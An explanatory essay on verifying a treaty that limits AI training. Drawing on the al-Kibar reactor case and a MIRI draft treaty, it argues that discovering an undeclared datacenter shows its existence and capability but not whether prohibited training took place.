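# Why discovering a datacenter does not prove prohibited AI training

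## What a verifier sees when a datacenter is found

A treaty limiting the training of powerful AI models would depend on verification, which means checking whether the states that signed it comply. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, describes verification in general as one party's ability to attest to what another party does. No treaty of this kind is in force, but researchers have drafted several. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of one. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. It would forbid any training run above a set amount of computation and require states to submit many smaller runs for approval.

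Suppose a treaty prohibits some kinds of AI training, and satellite pictures show a large building that no state has declared. Heavy power lines run to it, and rows of cooling machines stand along one wall. The verifier (the body or state that judges whether the inspected state is keeping to the treaty) can conclude that the building is very probably a datacenter. But the pictures give very little information about whether anyone has trained a forbidden model inside it.

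### The machines and the two jobs they do

A datacenter is one or more buildings full of computers that run around the clock. The computers in an AI datacenter train and run AI systems, and they use far more power in a given space than ordinary ones. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of a common Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A rack in a datacenter built for other work draws around 10 kilowatts. Fans cannot remove enough heat from the AI racks, so operators pump liquid across the chips and expel the heat through large outdoor machines, which satellites can detect.

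An AI chip is a processor designed to do a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia makes the best-known ones, and analysts use its H100 as a unit, expressing the power of a mixed collection of chips in H100-equivalents of about 990 trillion operations a second each. Epoch AI gives Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as examples of other companies' chips. A cluster is a group of chips connected by fast links (the interconnect) so that they can work on one job together.

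Engineers usually measure the size of a training run by the total FLOP it uses, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues begins at 10^24 FLOP, about 1/500 of that. A single H100 running at full speed would take about 32 years to reach that threshold. Ten thousand of them would take a little over a day, although real training never keeps chips at full speed.

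The treaty limits only one use of the chips, training AI models. An AI model consists of a huge set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training is the computation that sets the weights. The chips run a batch of text through the model, which predicts each next word, and compare the predictions with the actual words. They then work backwards through the model to find whether raising or lowering each weight would improve the predictions, adjust all the weights slightly, and move on to the next batch. A large training run repeats this for weeks or months across thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging their corrections over the interconnect.

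Inference is running a finished model to produce answers. The weights stay fixed, and the chips pass the user's question forward through the model repeatedly as they build the reply. This forward pass is also the first half of every training step. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which AI chips do well, and a large model needs several connected chips even to answer a question. An operator can switch a cluster from one job to the other by loading different software.

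The same hardware can do both training and inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists inference-only chips among the technologies whose development would have to start early for a treaty to rely on them. A state that bought ordinary commercial chips to run a chatbot for its citizens therefore owns machines that can also train models or run scientific simulations. Running the chatbot or the simulations adds nothing to a training total, however many FLOP they use.

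### Existence, capability and use

People who discuss a suspicious site tend to conflate three questions: whether it exists and is what it appears to be, what it could do, and what it has done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes "a large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used", and its verification scheme treats finding hidden datacenters and accounting for how known ones use their chip-time as separate tasks. When a hidden datacenter is discovered, the work of accounting for its chip-time begins.

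Satellite images work well for establishing that a datacenter exists, at least for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain why in *How to Catch a GPU*. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, yet its computers fit on roughly 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, compared with only 3% of smaller ones, so a bank of towers beside a small building is unusual. With a tenth of that computing power, a facility can use the kind of chiller found at hospitals and supermarkets, and with a hundredth it fits in a shipping container. Consistent with this, an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every datacenter above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the smaller ones. Koopmanschap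 and Barten note that the 10-megawatt detection threshold comes from this single open study and assumes nobody is trying to hide.

High, steady electricity demand does not show that a site houses AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point to smelters, paper mills and chemical plants with similar loads, and to 137 American cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. Cooling equipment rules out many of these alternatives, but it is evidence only of computers that produce a lot of heat. The verifier can only guess what type they are until someone sees one or traces the purchase.

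Estimating capability takes more work, although satellite images help. Epoch AI uses them to identify the type of cooling equipment, counts the units and the fans on each, and estimates how much power the computers could use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a facility's total power at around 1.3 times that of the computers alone. If the undeclared building has cooling for 130 megawatts, its computers could draw about 100. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough equivalence converts that to about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is also Epoch AI's figure for the cluster that trained Grok 4.

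That large number deserves attention, but it is an estimate of what would fit inside. The racks may be half empty, the chips may be older than the calculation assumes, or the links between them may be too slow for a big training job. A building that looks too small for a forbidden run may also have contributed to one, because Scher and Thiergart warn that training spread over several sites could let a number of modest datacenters act as a single large one.

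Even if the estimate is right and the site could break the limit, that does not show that it did. Under a treaty with a low limit, a great many sites would have that capability. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 datacenters above 10 megawatts worldwide. Most of those held ordinary computers, but any of them, if refitted with AI chips, would have enough power to pass 10^24 FLOP within days. A verifier who treated capability as proof would have to accuse them all. The verifier can clear a site that is too small and too isolated to have finished a forbidden run in the time available. Beyond that, greater capability mainly raises the stakes. A forbidden run on a cluster of 100,000 chips could produce a far more powerful model than one on a cluster of 5,000, so the verifier has good reason to look at the larger cluster first, even though its size is a poor guide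 to whether a run took place.

Finding a datacenter does not show what its computers are used for, and the treaty's limit on training depends on that use. Epoch AI has studied these buildings as closely as anyone working from public sources, and it concedes that after construction outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the computers. The owner may rent them out by the hour. A training run also ends, and somebody can copy the resulting file of weights to another building or country. A satellite image taken a week later would show the same roof and chillers. By then the chips may be lawfully answering customers' questions, whether or not they were earlier used for prohibited training.

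The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the location of computing resources and their split between training and inference as separate things that one could verify. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, chip monitoring starts with determining whether the chips are being used for training or inference. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips to determine this.

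Some rules make the existence of the site itself a breach. Scher and colleagues, for example, would ban any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Finding an undeclared hall full of AI chips would prove a breach of that rule, but it would not prove that the owner had trained a prohibited model, which is a more serious charge and the one people usually have in mind when they hear about a secret datacenter.

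### When a piece of evidence counts

Observers can agree on every detail of a photograph and still disagree about what it proves. Evidence favours one explanation over another when it is more likely if that explanation is true than if the other is. Evidence that is equally likely under both favours neither, however striking it is.

A photograph showing a hundred megawatts of cooling next to an undeclared building is strong evidence that the building is a datacenter, since a warehouse would not need those chillers. The chillers do not help determine whether the site trained a banned model or served customers, because both uses require a building full of hot chips and the same equipment to cool them. More pictures of the same kind, even if sharper or taken from a lower angle, would not change this, since they would only add detail about features that both uses share.

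A state's failure to declare the site is some evidence of prohibited training. A state that meant to break a training limit would want to hide where it did so, while a company running a chatbot has less reason to hide anything. But states routinely conceal military computing and intelligence work, and an official may have misread the reporting rules. The strength of this evidence depends on how often states hide lawful datacenters, and nobody has a good figure for that because no treaty obliges states to declare them.

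### The comparison with al-Kibar

Al-Kibar, in eastern Syria, is a well-known case of a secret facility that outsiders identified correctly. Israel bombed a building there in September 2007, and in April 2008 American intelligence officials told reporters that it had held a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help and able to produce plutonium for weapons. (Documents of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspection body, call the site Dair Alzour.) In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), one of the officials said that the building's purpose was hard to work out from overhead pictures, and that photographs from inside allowed analysts to conclude it was a reactor.

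A large datacenter is easier to recognize from the air than the Syrian reactor building was. The Syrian building had no large cooling system or power supply visible on the outside, and its builders had altered its outline with false walls. A hall with 100,000 AI chips has to release its heat in the open. This may encourage anyone who sees hidden AI projects as the successors of hidden reactors.

Inside the building, a reactor's purpose is easier to determine than a datacenter's. A reactor's construction largely determines its purpose. An inspector can see the vessel, the fuel channels and the lack of equipment for generating electricity, and the owners would have to rebuild the reactor to use it for something else. In a hall of AI chips, she can count the chips, read their model numbers and trace the cables connecting them. This is useful because it replaces the satellite estimate of the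 site's capability with a measured one. But the hall would look much the same whether the chips were training a banned model, answering users' questions or simulating the weather, and the operator could have switched from one to another in the minutes before she entered.

The claim to be tested is that entering a hall of AI chips, unlike entering a reactor hall, shows only what the equipment could do and not what it is for. Power measurements may weaken this claim. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports experiments in which a meter outside the chips could use patterns in the chips' power draw to detect training hidden in a declared inference workload. If such patterns remain detectable when an operator tries to disguise them, a verifier could learn more in the hall than is visible. But detecting them requires a meter on the power supply and time to record, and a verifier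 with a satellite picture has neither.

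## What settled the question at al-Kibar, and what it left open

In the spring of 2007, American analysts received the interior photographs that identified al-Kibar as a reactor, a year or two after they had first noticed the building. Syria buried the ruins after the bombing that September, and the IAEA did not close its investigation until September 2026. Even then, there was no firm answer to the 2008 question of whether Syria wanted the reactor for weapons.

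### Where the suspicion came from

The *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* traces the suspicion to information, received from 2001 onwards, about dealings between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrians. Analysts reviewing older material dated the first dealings to about 1997. By 2003 they judged that the dealings were probably nuclear because of who was involved, but they did not know what the project was or where to look for it. In 2005 they received indications of joint work in the Deir ez-Zor region of eastern Syria. They searched satellite pictures of the region and found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates. The only good earlier picture showed the building already finished on the outside.

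The analysts therefore had grounds for suspicion before they looked at the roof. An unexplained building in the desert is much more likely to be a reactor if North Korean nuclear specialists seem to be working nearby. A verifier who finds an undeclared datacenter in a routine search of satellite pictures must at first rely on the pictures alone.

Even after the bombing drew attention to the site, observers outside the intelligence services disagreed about whether it was a reactor. According to NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, a chronology of the case, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, published satellite photographs in October 2007 and cautiously supported the idea that it was. Joseph Cirincione, an expert on the spread of nuclear weapons, and Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, were sceptical. Crail's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian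 Nuclear Ties* reports that the IAEA examined satellite pictures at about that time and reached no conclusion.

### What the photographs showed

The reactor was gas-cooled and graphite-moderated. A reactor of this type has a core made of a large stack of graphite, with uranium rods in channels running through it. Uranium atoms release neutrons when they split, and the graphite slows the neutrons so that they split more atoms. Carbon dioxide gas carries away the heat. Some of the neutrons instead turn uranium into plutonium, which can serve as the explosive material in a nuclear weapon. The design runs on natural uranium, so its owner does not need an enrichment plant. But extracting the plutonium from the used fuel requires a separate chemical plant, called a reprocessing plant.

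The Americans had dozens of photographs taken with a handheld camera at different stages of construction. The officials would not say who took them or how they had reached Washington. One showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel before its installation, with small water pipes on the outside to protect the surrounding concrete from heat. Another showed the liner in place inside the concrete vessel. A third showed the vertical tubes for control rods and refuelling at the top of the vessel, before the builders had poured concrete around them. Their pattern resembled that at Yongbyon, the North Korean site whose reactor produced plutonium for the country's weapons. Earlier pictures of the exterior, taken before the Syrians added the false walls and roof, showed that the building's outline also resembled Yongbyon's.

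The officials said that only North Korea had built reactors of this type in the previous 35 years. A reporter at the briefing replied that the design was essentially that of Calder Hall, an old British plant, and had long been available. The resemblance was therefore much better evidence of what the machine was than of who had helped build it. To show that North Korea had helped, the officials relied mainly on other evidence, such as visits to Syria by senior North Koreans from Yongbyon and a cargo that had probably gone from North Korea to the site in 2006.

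Photographs of a reactor can prove something about a particular building only if someone can show that they were taken there. The analysts compared the handheld pictures with the overhead ones and found that the windows, doors and holes in the walls matched. In one case they traced a crawlspace in an interior photograph to a wall, then to a window and a ventilation duct, and found the same duct coming out of the same window in the satellite picture. The satellite picture showed where the interior photographs were taken, though it could not have identified the reactor itself.

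The bombing then exposed parts of the building that had not been visible from above. Israeli aircraft struck on 6 September 2007, before the Syrians had loaded fuel or started the reactor. Within days the Syrians began removing equipment, working at night or under tarpaulins, and on 10 October they blew up what remained. The demolition stripped away the lighter parts and left heavy reinforced concrete: the reactor vessel, the shielded rooms for heat exchangers and what was probably a pool for used fuel. The officials said these structures were where the photographs had led them to expect.

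### How the analysts ruled out other uses

The analysts worked through the possible peaceful uses of the riverside building at al-Kibar by asking what equipment each would need. A reactor that supplies electricity needs power lines and switching equipment to connect it to the grid, and al-Kibar had neither. An oil-fired power station would also draw cooling water from the river, but it would need fuel tanks and turbines, which the site lacked. Irrigation or a water treatment plant would have needed pipes leading from the site to the fields or the plant, and the analysts found none.

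Research was harder to rule out. The officials said only that the reactor was less suitable for research than Syria's publicly known nuclear facilities. Crail noticed that they were less specific about research than about electricity. A country can build a poor research reactor, or want a second one, so this part of the argument makes research an unlikely purpose but does not exclude it.

The missing power lines, which would have carried electricity out of al-Kibar, are easy to confuse with the apparent lack of a supply coming in. A reactor needs that supply, mainly to drive its pumps, whether or not it sends any electricity out. The officials had also said that the building showed no massive electrical supply from the outside, and Syria later argued that it could not have been a reactor because the area's electricity was unreliable and insufficient. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT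 Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) reported that the site had buried high-voltage distribution and transformer equipment. Inspectors had also seen all the river pumps running, and these alone would have used a large fraction of the electricity that such a reactor needs. The IAEA concluded that the supply was possibly sufficient.

The buried equipment shows why it is risky to infer that something is absent because a satellite picture doesn't show it. Analysts who saw no heavy power supply could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the building could not be a reactor. The argument that it was not a power station would be open to the same doubt if it rested only on overhead pictures, but the Americans also had interior photographs, from which they concluded that the reactor was not laid out to generate electricity.

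This method works when each possible use of a building requires fixed equipment that the others do not, which is rarely true of a datacenter full of AI chips.

### The IAEA's reconstruction

The IAEA came to the case late and had much less to examine. The United States gave it the intelligence in April 2008, and Syria let inspectors visit the site once, on 23 June. By then, according to NTI, the Syrians had bulldozed much of a neighbouring hill over the remains and put up a new building on top. Syria said the original building had been a military installation connected with missiles and unrelated to nuclear work. It refused further access, and from August 2009 it no longer answered the agency's questions about the site.

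The IAEA's assessment of May 2011 combined pictures, measurements of what was still standing and samples of dust. Some of the pictures came from governments with an interest in the outcome, so the agency tried to check them. It estimated the building's dimensions from commercial satellite pictures taken between 2001 and 2007, allowing for a considerable part below ground, and found them comparable to those of the reactor at Yongbyon, which produces about 25 megawatts of heat. Two governments supplied pictures of the ruins, and the agency obtained its own radar image, which agreed with them as far as its resolution allowed. The pictures showed a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield, a containment structure, shielding for heat exchangers and a pond for used fuel. From these and the American photographs, the IAEA estimated that the core had 843 fuel channels and produced 25 megawatts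 of heat or more.

The cooling system provided some of the strongest evidence. At al-Kibar, pumps raised water from the Euphrates to the building, and a second pipe led back to the river downstream. The IAEA calculated that the pumps could move enough water to cool a 25-megawatt reactor. By the rough conversion of Koopmanschap and Barten, 25,000 H100-equivalents produce about as much heat. A datacenter that size would also have to remove it, and one on a riverbank might use a similar system and show fewer chillers from the air.

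Syria gave another explanation for the pumps, saying they supplied a civilian water treatment plant about five kilometres to the east. The agency could check this in satellite pictures, where pipes leave traces. Before the bombing, nothing connected the pumps to the plant. Afterwards, the Syrians removed sections of the return pipe and laid a new, wide pipe from the pumps towards the plant.

The pipe that Syria added after the bombing is stronger evidence of a reactor than the tarpaulins and the night work. A state that had lost a secret missile workshop might also cover the ruins and clear them quickly, so this does little to distinguish a workshop from a reactor. The pipe made Syria's account of the pumps look true, though it had been false at the time of the bombing. Syria would have had much less reason to add the pipe if the building had been a missile workshop, which would not have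 needed the cooling system that the pipe helped to explain away.

The dust samples from June 2008 contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium, along with graphite and stainless steel. Syria said the uranium came from Israel's missiles. The IAEA judged this improbable given the particles' form and distribution, but it could not determine their source. The graphite and steel were weaker evidence. The graphite particles were too small for the laboratory to test whether they were as pure as reactor graphite has to be, and the types of steel had both nuclear and non-nuclear uses.

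The IAEA also examined Syria's purchases of barite, a mineral that builders add to concrete to make it block more radiation. The Syrian atomic energy authority bought large quantities of it between 2002 and 2006. Syria said the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. After the bombing, the authority asked the supplier to stop delivery, and the rest never arrived. The IAEA said only that it could not exclude a nuclear purpose. That conclusion is fair, because hospitals do need shielded rooms and a false entry in a shipping document can have many causes.

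Finally, the IAEA tested Syria's main claim by asking whether the building would have been suitable for assembling, storing or launching missiles. It considered the layout, the construction materials, whether the openings and hatches suited the handling of missiles, and how armies normally handle missiles. It also pointed out that a missile building would not need to be connected to pumps of that capacity. It concluded that a missile purpose was unlikely. This step matters because evidence that fits a reactor might also have fitted Syria's account. The agency compared the two explanations on the same facts, and Syria's explained the water supply, the building and the uranium less well.

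### The finding and the rule it rested on

The IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor and that Syria should have declared it. The agency does not require absolute proof for such a conclusion, and it acknowledged that it had lost a substantial amount of information in this case. It knew too little to assess three other sites in Syria that, according to the intelligence it had received, were connected to al-Kibar.

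On 9 June 2011 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of member states that oversees the agency, voted to adopt the resolution *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). Under a safeguards agreement, a state that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) accepts IAEA inspection. The Board found that Syria had breached its agreement by building a reactor without declaring it and by failing to provide design information, and that it was therefore in non-compliance. The Board reported Syria to the UN Security Council.

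The charge against Syria was narrow. Crail explains that a 1992 Board decision required Syria to hand over design information on any nuclear facility well before construction began. Syria had therefore already broken the rule when the building went up, although the reactor never ran or produced any plutonium. The Board expressed concern that it could not be confident Syria's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful, but it did not find that Syria had tried to make a weapon. It did not need to settle that question to find a breach, and a duty to declare large datacenters could similarly let a verifier find a breach without proving that a training run took place.

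The finding did not get inspectors back into the country's secret sites. In October 2011 Syria offered renewed access to al-Kibar, with conditions, but not to the three other locations, which it called irrelevant because, it said, the destroyed building had been for missiles. The IAEA rejected the offer, as its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2012) explains. Civil war followed, and the Islamic State controlled the site for about two years from 2015.

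### A reactor, but was it for weapons?

The American officials had gone further than the Board would. In 2007 they told President George W. Bush four things, and at the briefing they described how much confidence they had in each:

- The building was a nuclear reactor (high confidence).
- Syria and North Korea had been cooperating on nuclear matters for a decade (high confidence).
- North Korea was helping to build this particular reactor (medium confidence at the time of the bombing, and higher afterwards).
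- The reactor's purpose was to make plutonium for a weapons programme (low confidence).

The officials believed all four statements and graded each by how much direct evidence supported it. There was little for the last. They had not detected the other parts of a weapons programme, and they knew of no reprocessing plant in the area, which Syria would have needed to separate the plutonium from the used fuel. They also could not say where Syria would get its uranium. When a reporter asked whether they had found a mine or another source, they had nothing to share. Several reporters found it odd that the officials were so sure about the reactor but not about its purpose.

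The officials reached their view on weapons by elimination. They were certain the reactor would produce plutonium and could see no other use for it. They also judged that Syria would not have accepted the expense and political risk of a secret reactor for anything less than a weapons programme. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the same day, added that the cover-up after the bombing had reinforced the administration's confidence that the reactor was not meant for peaceful activities.

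David Albright, the president of the Institute for Science and International Security, had concluded from commercial satellite pictures the previous autumn that the building was a reactor. But he told reporters that civilian uses "cannot be dismissed out of hand", as quoted in APA's *Syrian envoy says CIA fabricated evidence*. He pointed out that almost all reactors produce plutonium, including those built for peaceful purposes. He added that Yongbyon had been partly a research project, which North Korea used to learn whether it could scale up the design to generate electricity efficiently. Albright thought the weapons explanation might well be true but that the case for it was "far less than ironclad". He also doubted that the reactor had been within weeks or months of starting.

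His objection weakens the officials' argument. If a small reactor without power lines can be a step towards a larger one with them, the absence of power lines does not rule out a civilian programme. The officials could answer that a civilian programme would have been easier to run in the open. Syria was entitled to build a peaceful reactor if it declared it, and a weapons programme would explain well why it kept this one secret. But secrecy can have other causes, and Syria habitually hid things from the agency, so the secrecy here is weaker evidence of a weapons programme.

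Other experts leaned towards the officials. Siegfried Hecker of Stanford University agreed that the reactor was poorly suited to making electricity. He called it the best path to bomb-grade plutonium and thought that making plutonium was most likely its main purpose. Anthony Cordesman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that Syria could have built a reprocessing plant quickly, so the lack of one was not a serious obstacle. Syria's ambassador in Washington, Imad Moustapha, denied everything and pointed out that the site had no checkpoints, air defences or barbed wire. That would be expected of an ordinary building, but also of a secret one whose owners hoped to avoid notice.

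### What the new government opened

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successors agreed to let the IAEA in. The agency had already collected samples in 2024 at three locations it linked to al-Kibar. At one of them, Shetty (2025) reports, it found many particles of processed natural uranium, some of which were consistent with the conversion of uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide. Conversion is an early step in making reactor fuel, and the finding suggested that Syria had worked with uranium outside any declared programme.

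On 17 July 2026 the Syrian government wrote to the IAEA about an undeclared site and invited the agency to inspect it. Inspectors went there in August. ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying they had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach scattered boxes. The boxes contained about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) puts the fuel rods at 55 tonnes; the rest was scrap and waste. According to the IAEA, Syria had made the fuel for the reactor at a plant inside the country.

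The inspectors also returned to al-Kibar, where excavators were uncovering what the Assad government had buried. They confirmed that the cooling system was consistent with that of a nuclear reactor. In its report of 1 September, the IAEA listed the reactor, the fuel plant and the fuel store as facilities that the former authorities should have declared. But according to *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026), the report still called it only "very likely" that the bombed site had been a reactor, the same phrase as in 2011. On 9 September the Board ended the finding of non-compliance without objection.

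The uranium fills the largest gap in the American case of 2008. Crail noted that year that Syria had no identifiable means of making fuel for the reactor, and sceptics could reasonably ask why anyone would build a reactor without fuel. In 2015 the Institute for Science and International Security asked where an alleged 50 tonnes of natural uranium had gone, an amount close to the 55 tonnes of rods that inspectors eventually found. The rods also make Syria's missile explanation almost impossible to sustain, since a missile workshop has no use for them, and they may be the source of the uranium dust of 2008.

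Syria had a fuel plant that the intelligence services had either missed or could not discuss in 2008. At the time, the failure to find one seemed to count against an imminent start, and the failure to find a reprocessing plant seemed to count against a weapons purpose. Since the services were silent about a fuel plant that existed, their silence about reprocessing is only weak evidence that Syria had no plans for it, though it is not evidence that Syria did. Inspectors visited two other locations on 19 August and found no nuclear material or equipment, but they were still waiting for the results of environmental samples, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*.

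The fuel is much weaker evidence about whether the reactor was meant for weapons. A reactor of this type burns the same natural uranium metal whether its owner wants plutonium for bombs, experience for a larger power station or a place to do research. The rods show that Syria meant to run the reactor, which few people still doubted, but they don't show why.

Inspectors could still recover this much after 19 years because the reactor left behind so much solid material, including concrete, pipes and tonnes of metal that had no other obvious use. A finished training run would leave no comparable physical remains.

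When Grossi spoke to reporters on 7 September, he separated what the reactor could do from what the people who ordered it had planned. His agency had by then seen the fuel and the cooling system, and he said that the reactor's "configuration" and "technical features" made it "very efficient in the production of fissile material" that could go directly into nuclear weapons. (Fissile material can sustain an explosive chain reaction.) In the same answer he said that "intentions cannot be judged". The Associated Press headline went further than he did, calling the reactor "configured for nuclear weapons".

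Some of the history may never be known. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports that Grossi had no mandate to investigate the North Korean connection any further. It also quotes the Institute for Science and International Security, which welcomed the new details but said that information was still missing about the project's full scope, including reprocessing.

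## Decide which rule the site would have to break

If the rule Syria broke had forbidden only plutonium production, the IAEA's Board would have had no case, since the reactor never ran. A verifier who finds an undeclared datacenter therefore has to know which rule she is applying before she can say what evidence is missing. A treaty could require states to declare large clusters, ban training above a set amount of computation, ban all large training while allowing inference, or limit models' capabilities.

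### A duty to declare

Under a duty to declare, a state must report every cluster above a certain size, whatever the cluster is for. Article V of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, covers any set of AI chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together over a network. Three ordinary servers in one building, with eight H100s each, exceed the limit.

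Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to bring all such clusters into declared facilities and give a register of them to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Large datacenters could stay where they were and remain privately owned, as long as their owners accepted monitoring.

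Suppose a building with cooling for 100,000 H100s is missing from the register. The limit is so low that the verifier's uncertainty about the building's size hardly matters. Even if 99% of the racks were empty, it would hold about 1,000 H100-equivalents, more than 60 times the limit. The verifier's main uncertainty after seeing the pictures is whether the machines are AI chips at all, since a cryptocurrency mine would break no rule.

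Whether an unlisted site breaks the rule also depends on the date. During the first 120 days, an unlisted cluster may just not have been declared yet. Later, a new site could open between two updates of the register, although the state should have given notice of the chips moving in. Article V's duty applies to chips, so an empty building with finished chillers does not breach it. The rule that Syria broke applied before construction began. A treaty could copy it by requiring states to declare any building with, say, more than 10 megawatts of cooling before work starts. Satellite pictures alone could then prove a breach, but the register would also list many ordinary datacenters and perhaps some factories.

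Once the verifier has excluded these possibilities, the site's location and size are enough to establish a violation, as they were at al-Kibar. The state has broken the treaty whether the chips trained a banned model, ran a chatbot or were never installed, so the violation does not prove that forbidden training took place.

The draft attaches different consequences to the two charges. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. This would settle the kind of question about intentions that the IAEA left open in Syria. But the assumption applies to AI development beyond the limits, and an undeclared hall is not yet evidence of that. According to the *Summary* (2026), an informal guide to the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute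 (MIRI), countries that confirm a violation could demand more monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions. Cyber or military attacks on a site are a last resort and require credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. A verifier who treated an incomplete register as evidence of such an attempt could help start a war over a reporting offence.

### How low to set the limit

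Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents as a compromise. They write that finding datacenters with 100,000 chips is easy and finding those with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and they think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would own enough to break the rule by accident. MIRI compares such a cluster to the one at a well-funded university laboratory.

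Almost any hall of AI chips exceeds such a low limit, so finding an unreported one would almost certainly prove a violation. But the limit also covers a great many harmless sites, and some of their owners would miss the reporting deadline or misread the rules. A verifier who found 24 unreported H100s in a physics department would have proved a violation but learned almost nothing about the state's intentions.

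A limit of 10,000 chips would exempt the physics department and roughly match the size of hall that satellites can detect. A state could hardly claim to have overlooked a hall that large, so its failure to declare one would be stronger evidence that it had something to hide. But the state could lawfully leave any number of 9,000-chip halls undeclared, and each could perform more than 10^24 FLOP within days. A verifier who found one could not report a breach unless she could prove that prohibited training had taken place.

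One could reasonably object that a limit of 16 H100s is lower than it needs to be. Running at half speed, 16 H100s would take about 2,000 years to match the computation that went into Grok 4, and models of that size have not yet caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues answer that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for five years, the 2,000 years would shrink to about eight. For this reason, their draft also restricts research into more efficient training. The limit could safely be higher if those restrictions work, but even 16 chips will eventually be too many if they fail.

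A treaty could also lower the limit in steps. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might declare everything above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and everything above 10,000 in the next thirty, so that states must declare more as intelligence services become better able to check. They cite the 1963 nuclear test ban as a precedent, since it left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. However, states would have longer to hide the smaller sites.

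### A ban above a compute threshold

The idea of banning training above a fixed amount of computation is older than this draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium of this kind, with principles borrowed from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues set three thresholds:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, the state must report a training run before it starts, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing.
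- Above 10^23 FLOP, nobody may further train a model that existed before the treaty.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model at all, unless the Coalition Technical Body grants an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

The top threshold is a little below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the threshold by then.

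Under such a ban, finding the datacenter proves only that the state has machines it could use to break the ban. The verifier would still have to show that the chips trained a model, that the run passed the threshold, that it took place after the treaty came into force and that no exception covered it. Passing the threshold is especially hard to prove because compute adds up over the whole run. An inspector who finds the chips training on one day has not shown that the run will reach 10^24 FLOP, and the operator can say that it will stop well short.

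She may also need to know whether the chips were training a new model or an older one. Training a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would be lawful with approval, but further training an older model with the same amount would use five times the limit. The two runs could look similar from outside the chips, so she might have to see the code or the starting weights to tell them apart.

At a hidden site, the lowest threshold helps the verifier most. Inspectors have to be present at a facility to approve a training run, so they cannot have approved one at a site the state never declared. Any training run there above 10^22 FLOP is therefore a breach. The verifier still has to prove that the computation was training, but has to prove only a hundredth as much of it as for an outright banned run.

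The head of the Coalition Technical Body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. A verifier would therefore have to compare a past run with the threshold in force when the run took place.

### A ban on all large training

A treaty could instead forbid large-scale training altogether and leave inference unrestricted. The verifier would no longer need a running total, because a reliable observation of thousands of chips training together would be enough to show a violation, even if it covered only a single day. Discovering the site would still not prove a violation by itself.

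The treaty would also have to define training. Scher and colleagues include any computation that adjusts a model's weights by a learning method, from building a new model to fine-tuning (adjusting a finished model for a particular use). They exclude methods that don't change the weights, such as giving the model better instructions. If a treaty used this definition without an exception, a weather service that trained a large forecasting model would be in breach.

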